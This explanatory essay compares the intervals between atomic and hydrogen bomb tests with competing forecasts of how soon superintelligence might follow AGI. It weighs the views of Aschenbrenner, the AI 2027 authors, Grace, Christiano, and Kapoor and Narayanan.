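# How Fast Follow-on Capabilities Arrive After a First Technological Breakthrough

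## What is being compared: first breakthroughs, successors and rivals

Technologies that bear on the power of states, such as nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and spacecraft, have tended to arrive in steps. Someone gets a first version to work, and later someone builds on it to do something the first version could not. The time between steps has varied widely. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, a little over seven years later. China went from one to the other in under three years, and France took more than eight. These gaps interest people who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them expect a much stronger AI to follow the first one that transforms society, and they disagree about how soon.

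### Two gaps that begin in July 1945

Two easily confused gaps start from that first American atomic test. The United States took about 87 months to test its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took about 49 months to test an atomic bomb of its own, which it did on 29 August 1949, according to *International Day against Nuclear Tests*, a page from the CTBTO, the body that monitors the ban on nuclear testing.

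The 87 months are a *successor interval*, the time one country or developer takes to get from a proof of concept to a successor capability. A *proof of concept* is the first working demonstration of a new capability, even if no one can use it yet. A *successor capability* is a later capability that builds on the first and changes what its owner can do. The 49 months are a *rival lag*, the time between the leader's first demonstration of a capability and a rival's demonstration of the same one.

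The rival lag and the successor interval measure different kinds of work. Soviet physicists after 1945 knew that an atomic bomb was possible and had a good deal of the American design. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls Soviet spying on the American and British programmes a dramatic success. The Americans, by contrast, had no working hydrogen bomb to copy, so a short rival lag is weak evidence for a short successor interval. Each step also has its own rival lag. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, about three years after the American test and roughly a year less than its lag with the atomic bomb.

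People also confuse the rival lag with the successor interval when they discuss AI, and someone who is right about one can be badly wrong about the other. The rival lag is how far the next company is behind the leader, and the successor interval is how long it takes the leader to get something much better.

### Atomic, boosted and hydrogen bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In practice, bombs use certain forms of uranium or plutonium. Engineers express a nuclear explosion's energy, or yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test* gives an estimated yield of 22 kilotons (22,000 tons of TNT) for the Soviet device of 1949, and American bombs of the late 1940s were in the same range.

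A boosted bomb is still an atomic bomb, with a little fusion added. Fusion is the joining of light nuclei, here those of heavy forms of hydrogen. According to the US National Academies' *Glossary of Key Terms from the 2010 CTBT NIE*, the fusion directly supplies only a small fraction of the yield. It mostly releases extra neutrons, which split more of the heavy nuclei, so the same material gives a bigger explosion. Single-stage bombs like this can reach hundreds of kilotons, with a theoretical ceiling of around one megaton (a million tons of TNT).

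A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, often a boosted one, to set off a separate and much larger fusion stage. The American test of 1952 yielded 10.4 megatons.

The Atomic Archive's *"Mike" Device is Tested* puts the hydrogen device at over 450 times the power of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Smithsonian Magazine puts it at 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the usual figure of about 15 kilotons for Hiroshima makes it nearer 700. Both comparisons use the atomic bombs of 1945, and later ones were much more powerful. About two weeks after the hydrogen test, the United States exploded a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb at the same Pacific atoll. The hydrogen device was about 20 times as powerful as that bomb, the best atomic bomb of the time. Ordinary improvement had made the atomic bomb some 25 times stronger in seven years without a second breakthrough, so comparing a successor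 with the first crude version counts that improvement as part of the successor's gain.

A separate second stage distinguishes a hydrogen bomb from a boosted bomb. The share of energy from fusion is a poor guide, because fission in a layer of uranium around the fusion fuel generally contributes more than half of a hydrogen bomb's yield, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016). In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that drew on fusion but had a single stage. The Soviet interval is four years if that device counts as the successor, and six if the successor must have two stages, which the Soviet Union did not achieve until 1955.

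### Where an interval starts and where it ends

The American device of 1952, code-named Mike, illustrates the difficulty of deciding what counts as a first breakthrough. It weighed 82 tons, and Fabry (2015) notes in *What the First H-Bomb Test Looked Like* that it was not a deliverable weapon. The Atomic Archive lists at least 140,000 pounds for the device and another 24,000 for its refrigeration equipment, and adds that even the largest planes could not have dropped it. The National Academies reserve the word "bomb" for nuclear devices that are ready for delivery. By that definition, the United States had shown by the end of 1952 that a hydrogen bomb would work, but did not yet have one.

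The United States attacked Hiroshima with an atomic bomb three weeks after the first atomic test in July 1945. But after the hydrogen test, it took 16 months to begin testing designs that an aircraft could carry, the heaviest of which weighed just under 40,000 pounds, and about two more years to have hundreds of any one model. Any of these events could reasonably mark the end of the interval being measured, and there are just as many possible starting points.

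| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists first think a fusion bomb possible (1941) | First hydrogen bomb test (November 1952) | about 11 years |
| First atomic test (July 1945) | First hydrogen bomb test (November 1952) | 87 months |
| President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb (January 1950) | First hydrogen bomb test (November 1952) | 33 months |
| First atomic test (July 1945) | First tests of designs an aircraft can carry (March 1954) | about 104 months |
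| First atomic test (July 1945) | 275 bombs of a single model built (July 1956) | about 132 months |

All five rows cover the same country and the same weapon, but the times range from 33 months to eleven years, a fourfold difference. A writer could accurately quote the shortest time to argue that second steps come fast, or the longest to argue that they come slowly.

Even the question of whether the second step was quicker than the first has no single answer. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, which puts the atomic bomb 79 months from its basic discovery, well under the eleven years from the first thought of a fusion bomb to its test. But Ord reports that the American atomic programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the three years after the government committed itself. Measured from a serious commitment, each bomb took about three years.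 (What filled the rest of the time is a separate matter.)

Which two events to compare depends on the question. The time from decision to test gives some idea of how fast a determined programme can work. Military planners would care more about the time from one usable weapon to the next, or from one large stock to the next; as late as 1948 the United States had fewer than 100 atomic bombs. For comparing countries, the time between first tests is the most practical measure, mainly because a nuclear explosion has a definite date and is harder to hide than an early idea or a private decision. Fabry relates that within three hours of the 1952 explosion, two reporters asked officials to confirm a hydrogen bomb test, and both had the highly secret detonation time right. The drawback of this measure is that it treats the 1952 device, an 82-ton installation on a Pacific island, as if it were already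 a weapon.

### The AI question

In this comparison, the counterpart of the atomic bomb is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything a skilled person can do at a computer. The counterpart of the hydrogen bomb is superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills, and most later definitions are similar. The question is how long superintelligence would take to follow AGI, which is a successor interval. The time other companies or countries would take to reach AGI after the first is a rival lag.

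Choosing start and end events causes more trouble for AI than for bombs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind analysis, defines AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Its superintelligence must outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. (The 2010 limit prevents the experts from winning by building a superintelligence first.) A system that performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, falls between the two. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding, and its definition of superintelligence requires only an AI much better than the best individual humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the definitions differ, two forecasters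 who expect the same course of events could publish intervals that differ by years.

There is also unlikely to be an event as clear as a nuclear test to settle the date of the first AGI. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and allow that progress along it may be uneven, with a system far ahead of people at some tasks and still behind at others. They say the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things.

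The third basic term is *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as equivalent to more hardware, by multiplying three yearly rates. Each year, the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, and they warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller.

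The AI equivalent of the 82-ton device might be a system that works but costs so much to run that hardly anyone can use it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed task falls by a factor of four each year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. So there could be a wait between an AI proof of concept and wide use, as there was with the hydrogen bomb, though it might well be shorter. A trained model is a file that takes almost no work to copy, whereas the United States had to manufacture every bomb. The number of copies that can run at once depends on the available compute, and a developer that has just trained a very large model already owns a lot of it.

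### Why anyone looks to history

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the time from AGI to superintelligence cannot be measured, and extrapolating from current AI is of limited use. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably forecast today how quickly AI will become more capable. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AIs working together, and AI that improves AI. Only the first has a past record to project from. Older technologies provide another kind of evidence by showing how long a second step took to follow the first.

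This evidence comes from only the five countries known to have tested two-stage hydrogen bombs: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France. Public information does not settle whether India, Israel or North Korea has such a weapon. The five intervals range from under three years to more than eight, which shows that the gap is not a fixed property of the physics. Five cases are too few to estimate a probability for the next technology, even if that technology closely resembles a bomb.

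Ord writes about the making of the first atomic bomb with AI and other technologies in mind, and is careful about how far the comparison holds. The bomb is a useful case because historians have studied it very thoroughly and all five major powers in the Second World War attempted it, which makes it something close to a natural experiment. But the new technologies are not weapons, the world was not on the brink of total war when Ord wrote, and companies may take the place of national programmes. Ord adds that chance plays a part, so even a rerun under the same conditions might come out differently. Ord therefore suggests reading the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and not as a map. That seems about right for the first bomb, and the gap between the first bomb and the second calls for even more caution, because a single different decision could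 have moved the date by years.

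## The view that the second step comes soon and matters more

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws a bolder lesson from the same seven years. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that people remember the atomic bomb but underrate the hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the Super. He similarly expects AGI to be important but superintelligence to matter more, and thinks superintelligence will probably follow AGI within about a year.

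OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says it was for seeking outside comments on a safety document, which the company considered a leak. He then founded a fund that invests in AGI, so he has a financial stake in fast progress. That is a reason to check his arithmetic, most of which he shows.

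### The Bomb and the Super

Aschenbrenner writes that hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of conventional bombs in the Tokyo air raids of 1945, and that a single atomic bomb had similar destructive power later that year. Seven years later, the hydrogen bomb multiplied the yield about a thousandfold, and one device held more explosive power than all the bombs dropped in the Second World War. He calls the atomic bomb "a more efficient bombing campaign" and the hydrogen bomb a weapon that could annihilate a country. He attributes much of the Cold War's danger to military planners who replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without changing their war plans.

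A thousandfold slightly overstates the increase in yield over the Hiroshima bomb, and greatly overstates it over the best fission bomb of 1952. The area a blast flattens also grows more slowly than the yield, roughly as its two-thirds power, so a thousandfold larger explosion destroys about a hundred times the area. That is still a huge change, since one bomb could now wreck a large city and its suburbs instead of just the middle of a city.

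On this view, AGI is like the atomic bomb because both do something familiar more cheaply, which for AGI is skilled work. Superintelligence would do things that no number of people could.

### Four premises

Aschenbrenner's case for a short gap does not depend on bombs. It comes down to four premises:

1. AGI can do AI research.
2. Its developer can run many millions of copies.
3. That much extra labour compresses about ten years of progress in algorithms into a year or less.
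4. An AI with that much additional progress behind it is a superintelligence.

To support the first premise, he describes the job of an AI researcher as reading papers, thinking of questions, coding experiments to answer them and interpreting the results. All of this can be done at a computer, so AI could take over AI research before it can handle robots or laboratory biology. He also thinks the job is easier than it looks, since several of the field's major advances of the past decade were simple changes to existing designs. In 2024 he thought AI could easily reach the level of the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

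To estimate the number of copies, Aschenbrenner assumes tens of millions of AI chips in 2027, at about $1 per chip per hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The chips could therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He keeps half the chips for experiments, which leaves enough for about 100 million copies. The developer could instead run fewer, faster copies, perhaps a million at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner admits that 100 tokens a minute is a guess, but even if people think ten times faster, there would still be ten million extra researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers he estimates a leading laboratory has.

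The third premise uses Aschenbrenner's unit of progress, the order of magnitude (OOM), which is a tenfold increase in effective compute from either more hardware or better algorithms. He puts algorithmic progress at about 0.5 OOMs a year, or a little over threefold, which is close to the rate that Genewein and colleagues use. Ten years at that rate gives five OOMs, a 100,000-fold gain, and he thinks automated researchers could achieve that or more in one year. Research would have to go ten times faster with up to a million times the labour. He leaves this much room for inefficiency mainly because the automated researchers would compete for the computing power to run experiments.

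The step from five orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute to superintelligence is the least secure part of the argument. Situational Awareness attributes the four years of progress from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 to a scale-up of about five OOMs, and likens that progress to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner then imagines a second jump of the same size, starting from an AI that is already as good as an expert. But nobody has observed what 100,000 times more effective compute does for a system at that level. He notes that the Go program AlphaGo soon passed human players once it played against itself, but Go has clear rules and a winner, which much research lacks.

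Aschenbrenner does not expect all this to happen overnight. His main forecast is about a year from fully automated AI research to superintelligence, with a few months or a few years also possible. He gives a slower schedule as well, in case the last parts of a researcher's job prove hard to automate:

- 2026 or 2027: AI engineers with blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times faster.
- 2027 or 2028: AI does more than 90% of the research, which goes at least 3 times faster.
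- 2028 or 2029: research goes at least 10 times faster and leads to superintelligence.

The first line of that schedule looks about right so far. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast. The evidence behind that estimate varies widely. A study by the evaluation group METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff put their own at about 4 times. These figures are for coding; for research labour as a whole, the same post cites a private estimate of 1.7 times. The argument depends mostly on the later lines of the schedule, which nobody can check yet.

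### From I. J. Good to AI 2027

Aschenbrenner begins with a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

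Good argues that improvement would continue but gives no timescale, so each round could take a week or twenty years. He also starts from a machine that already meets most definitions of superintelligence, so his explosion comes after the step from AGI to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner starts instead from AI that only matches good researchers, and makes up for the lower quality with a huge number of copies. This turns Good's idea into a claim about that earlier step.

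Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three ways in which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. Aschenbrenner relies on software, as does AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) points out that developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

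Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole research job. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any person at that job, and a superintelligence is vastly better at every cognitive task. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power, and how many times faster the work would go with AI.

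| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | Research speed with AI | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

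The scenario takes nine months from the first milestone to the last, and the median forecast is 13 months. Both are close to Aschenbrenner's estimate, but in his forecast AI compresses about ten years of human progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimates add up to more than a century of human work, partly because they hold computing power and the number of researchers fixed, and fitting that into a year requires far larger speed-ups. The two forecasts therefore agree less than they seem to, and I would not count them as two independent measurements.

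The forecast is also very uncertain. The 80% range for how long humans alone would take to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Scott Alexander, another co-author, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster. The short interval depends on many such modest gains building on one another.

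### What the AI 2027 authors have changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the original model with one that put the full automation of coding three to five years later. The new model also lengthened the typical time from there to superintelligence, though it still gave a 38% chance of a gap as short as the old median. The gap grew mainly because of a new treatment of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before, so progress kept accelerating. In the new model's middle case, if only taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, though growth in computing power and better coding can still drive progress.

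Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction. It brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original work, writes in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the two forecasters "snapped back" after drifting towards its more cautious view for a year.

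Most public attention goes to these dates, which are for the first step. Estimates of the gap between the first and second steps have moved less. Lifland wrote in an April 2026 comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that, with Kokotajlo's settings, the model takes one year to go from automated coding to superintelligence. If Lifland changes only the estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, the model takes 1.75 years. The two close colleagues therefore differ by nine months because of one rate that hardly anyone has measured.

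In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave his own median as two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with about a one-in-five chance of more than ten. Automated coding comes before AGI, so his typical gap between AGI and superintelligence must be shorter. Subtracting one published date from another gives the wrong gap. Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.25 years, because the long tails of very late outcomes push the dates apart.

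In its latest revision, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and it shortened its timelines slightly. But it also added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from its latest research, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland raised his estimate for research taste after seeing results from a forthcoming test. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowdown, although the group would prefer one. Its July 2026 essay AI 2040 proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and is not a new forecast.

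### Larger and sooner are separate claims

Aschenbrenner's comparison combines the claim that the second step matters more strategically than the first with the claim that it arrives quickly. Neither claim implies the other, since a second step could come within a year and add little, or matter far more than the first but take thirty years.

Nuclear history gives some support to the claim that the second step matters more. The hydrogen bomb built on the atomic bomb and made it much easier to destroy whole countries, so at least one successor has been enormously important. It is harder to say how much more it mattered than the atomic bomb, because a few hundred of the best fission bombs of 1952 could also have destroyed a country. The same difficulty arises with AI. If a company can run 100 million copies of an AGI, AGI is already far more than a cheaper way to do familiar work, so the second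 step would have to do more to surpass it.

The stronger version of the claim is that superintelligence would bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Aschenbrenner compares a country without superintelligence to a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets facing a modern army. Alexander says superintelligence would be decisive in the way nuclear weapons are, but his example is a country that has them against one that has none. Kokotajlo, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, compares a rival's intelligence explosion to a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. Alexander and Kokotajlo therefore treat superintelligence as the equivalent of the first nuclear bomb, while Aschenbrenner treats AGI as the equivalent.

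The difference matters because the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not dominate the world. Alexander attributes this to restraint: the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union, and the government declined. The United States may also have lacked the means, since it still had few bombs in 1948. By the time the hydrogen bomb arrived, the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs. So the nuclear case supports the idea that a second step can greatly increase destructive power, but it is not an example of a second step that let a country take over the world.

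The hydrogen bomb precedent gives even less support to the claim about speed. Aschenbrenner writes that the hydrogen bomb came "just 7 years later", but he expects superintelligence about a year after AGI. Even China, the fastest of the five countries, took more than two years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. People had to do the research for both weapons, because an atomic bomb can set off a hydrogen bomb but cannot help design one. AGI could do the research for its own successor, and the one-year forecast depends on this difference.

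Aschenbrenner draws another nuclear parallel, to the chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it in 1933 but could convince nobody, and even after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr preferred to play down the prospect of a bomb. This is a fair warning against dismissing an idea because it sounds wild, but it is poor evidence that a particular wild idea is right, since people remember Szilard and have forgotten most of those whose alarming theories came to nothing.

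Without research automation, Aschenbrenner's trends imply a much longer wait. He puts growth in computing power at about 0.5 OOMs a year, the same rate as for algorithms, so the two together would take about five years to provide the five OOMs. Five years happens to fall within the range of the five hydrogen bomb programmes.

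## The views that expect a slower second step or draw no lesson from the bomb

Some researchers doubt the one-year forecast because they think nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI, since the physics behind their sudden leap has no known counterpart in computing. Others hardly mention bombs and argue that people and institutions set the pace of change, however fast the technology improves. The two positions are independent, so a person can reject the nuclear comparison and still expect superintelligence within a year of AGI.

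### A leap that came from physics

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight, but by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, gives these figures in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) and asks what they imply for AI.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the jump in explosive power in years of progress at the earlier rate. Between gunpowder and the best chemical explosive of 1942, power per kilogram rose only a few times over in more than a thousand years. At that rate, explosives would have needed about 7,000 more years to match the Nagasaki bomb. Other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000. Grace adds that even if the gain had come gradually over the seven years after the discovery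 of fission, each of those years would have equaled about a thousand years of earlier progress.

Grace's explanation in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) is that nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. In her table, hydrogen holds the most energy of the chemical fuels, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, and decaying tritium holds the least of the nuclear ones, at more than 580,000.

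A gap in what physics allows does not guarantee a gap in performance between successive products. The first turbojet cars to beat piston-engined cars beat them only slightly and then kept improving, and the first nuclear bombs might likewise have been feeble. Grace thinks critical mass ruled that out, because a chain reaction needs a certain amount of material packed closely together. One reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only 10 tons of TNT, but that weapon was so small that its power per kilogram still far exceeded any chemical explosive's.

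Grace sees no obvious counterpart to this energy gap in AI. She also separates it from another nuclear comparison, used by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a self-improving AI might behave like a pile of uranium. The pile does little until it reaches critical mass, then reacts much faster than the people who assembled it can act. But that comparison describes how a single pile behaves, and chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, so it does not explain the historical leap. Grace concludes that the bomb's history gives little reason to think AI is especially likely to advance abruptly.

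Her argument concerns the first nuclear step. The second was smaller on the same measure, since fusion releases only three or four times as much energy per kilogram as fission. The 82-ton Mike device and the best fission bomb of 1952, which weighed about four tons, each released around 130,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. Like the turbojet car, the hydrogen bomb therefore started about level with the best of the old technology but had far more room to improve. By 1960 the best ratio was 5 million. If a successor can matter that much without a large gap in energy per kilogram, the lack of such a gap in AI is weak evidence against a dramatic second step.

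### The same leap in dollars

Power per kilogram matters most for delivering a bomb. On cost, the atomic bomb at first hardly improved on TNT. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) puts an early bomb at about $25 million and the equivalent TNT at $21 million. AI Impacts later estimated the cost per ton of explosive power in 2014 dollars: about $10,500 for TNT, $16,800 for an early atomic bomb, and $111,000 for the same bomb with a share of the development costs. The comparison slightly favors TNT, because its figure covers only the raw explosive.

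The AI researcher Paul Christiano also measures the jump by cost in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, but he counts deaths as well as tons. He uses an estimate of roughly $10,000 per death for firebombing and about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. At those rates, killing as many people as two atomic bombs would have cost about $2 billion with firebombs, which is close to what the whole American programme had spent. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100 bombs, he thinks atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper. He concludes that the weapon took four years to make and another four to become much better than conventional explosives, at a time when the economy took 20 years to double.

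Eight years is still fast. But Christiano thinks the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, so the bomb is a poor guide to what usually happens. He also notes that bombs require large-scale manufacturing, whereas information technology can change much more quickly, so his eight-year figure is not a minimum for AI.

By his dates, the atomic bomb gained a clear cost advantage at about the time Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, so it was still becoming cheap when work on its successor began in earnest. An AGI too expensive for most uses could likewise be good enough to help build the next system.

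A reader of Christiano's post objected that measuring by dollars and tons of TNT misses what had changed. Some conventional bombing campaigns did more damage than the atomic attacks, but now one bomber that got through could cripple a city. The reader proposed measuring the time needed per target. Grace had raised a similar doubt, since one plane replaced many, and planes and their crews cost far more than the bombs. Another reader answered that the lone bombers of 1945 got through because nobody was watching for them, and that slow planes with heavy bombs might not have reached a well-defended city. The leap could therefore be worth 7,000 years of progress or almost none, depending on the measure. The same problem applies to AI. An AGI that costs as much as the staff it replaces would look like no progress if measured by cost, even if it could supply a thousand experts overnight.

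### What scholars use the analogy for

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology are not trying to forecast the interval between a first breakthrough and the next. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early handling of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. None of these areas concerns the time between the atomic and hydrogen bombs, partly because Hatz excluded works that make no recommendations about AI governance or risk, which would rule out a pure forecast. But even the historical studies of the early nuclear years mostly cover 1938 to 1951, so they stop just short of the first hydrogen bomb test.

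Hatz finds that researchers consistently point to the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software with uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Many of them therefore doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would succeed.

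Hatz still defends the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI, because several of its uses do not require the two technologies to be very similar. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts such as deterrence. The failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union rejected, is a warning about plans that lock in one country's lead. Since governments once seriously discussed giving up their nuclear monopoly, it is also easier to raise equally bold proposals for AI.

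The atomic bomb's timeline can help forecast software's only if the two technologies are alike in whatever determined the timing. Two of their differences directly affect timing. Software can be copied without a factory, and a private company doesn't have to wait for a president's order.

### If the analogy fails

Rejecting the nuclear comparison weakens one argument for a fast second step but not the main one, because Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on automated research. Anyone who rejects the comparison also cannot cite the seven years between the atomic and hydrogen bombs as a sign that superintelligence will be slow to arrive. The speed of the second step remains uncertain, and Grace does not claim to resolve that uncertainty.

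Gradual progress can still be fast. AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, expects growth to keep getting faster without sudden jumps. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

### People and institutions as the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of what the fast forecasters say about the technology. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed more than the pace of progress in capabilities will.

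Kapoor and colleagues object equally to people who assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle and to people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Sceptics often end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether regulators could make trials faster without defeating their purpose.

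The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes their expectation that the largest economic and social effects will take decades. In passages reproduced by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor say this would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. To that extent, they are answering a different question from how fast follow-on capabilities arrive. For example, a laboratory could build a superintelligence in 2029 and hospitals could still take until 2050 to reorganise around it.

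Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, make a claim about the successor itself in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which both camps wrote together. The statement describes "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can develop it inside a laboratory, because they expect it to need repeated real-world feedback, which takes time. Their original essay contrasts AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of improvement had to be safe enough for real roads.

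They also doubt that more research means faster progress. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, yet one basic design has dominated for most of a decade, and the field neglected neural networks for many years before that. Nathan Lambert argues similarly in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI does help with AI research and should bring a year or more of rapid progress, but that this does not lead to a fast takeoff.

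Recent tests give this side some support. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. To test open-ended work, the team gave an AI system the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature news report, the system ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently. But it settled on hypotheses too early, did not backtrack when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. The authors gave it 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 out of 6 for the other.

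Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar result from a different test. They asked recent models to find a training method as good as one in a paper the models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Together the tests cover only three research problems, and other researchers told Nature that tighter controls on the system could fix some of the faults in Kapoor's test. The tests are good evidence that AI could not yet do a researcher's whole job in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about what it will be able to do in 2028.

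In a September 2026 note, Narayanan sets those weaknesses aside as possibly temporary and argues that even complete automation of tasks would not by itself cause an explosion. He observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He makes an exception for a fully closed loop in which AI builds its own successor, because that could remove the human bottleneck. He and Kapoor had already written, in a passage that Asterisk quotes, that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

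### Does slow adoption delay the next model?

The AI Futures Project replies that slow adoption of AI in the rest of the economy need not slow the laboratories. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can put new ones to work immediately. Building the hydrogen bomb likewise did not depend on society adopting nuclear energy. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954, about a year and a half after the Mike test.

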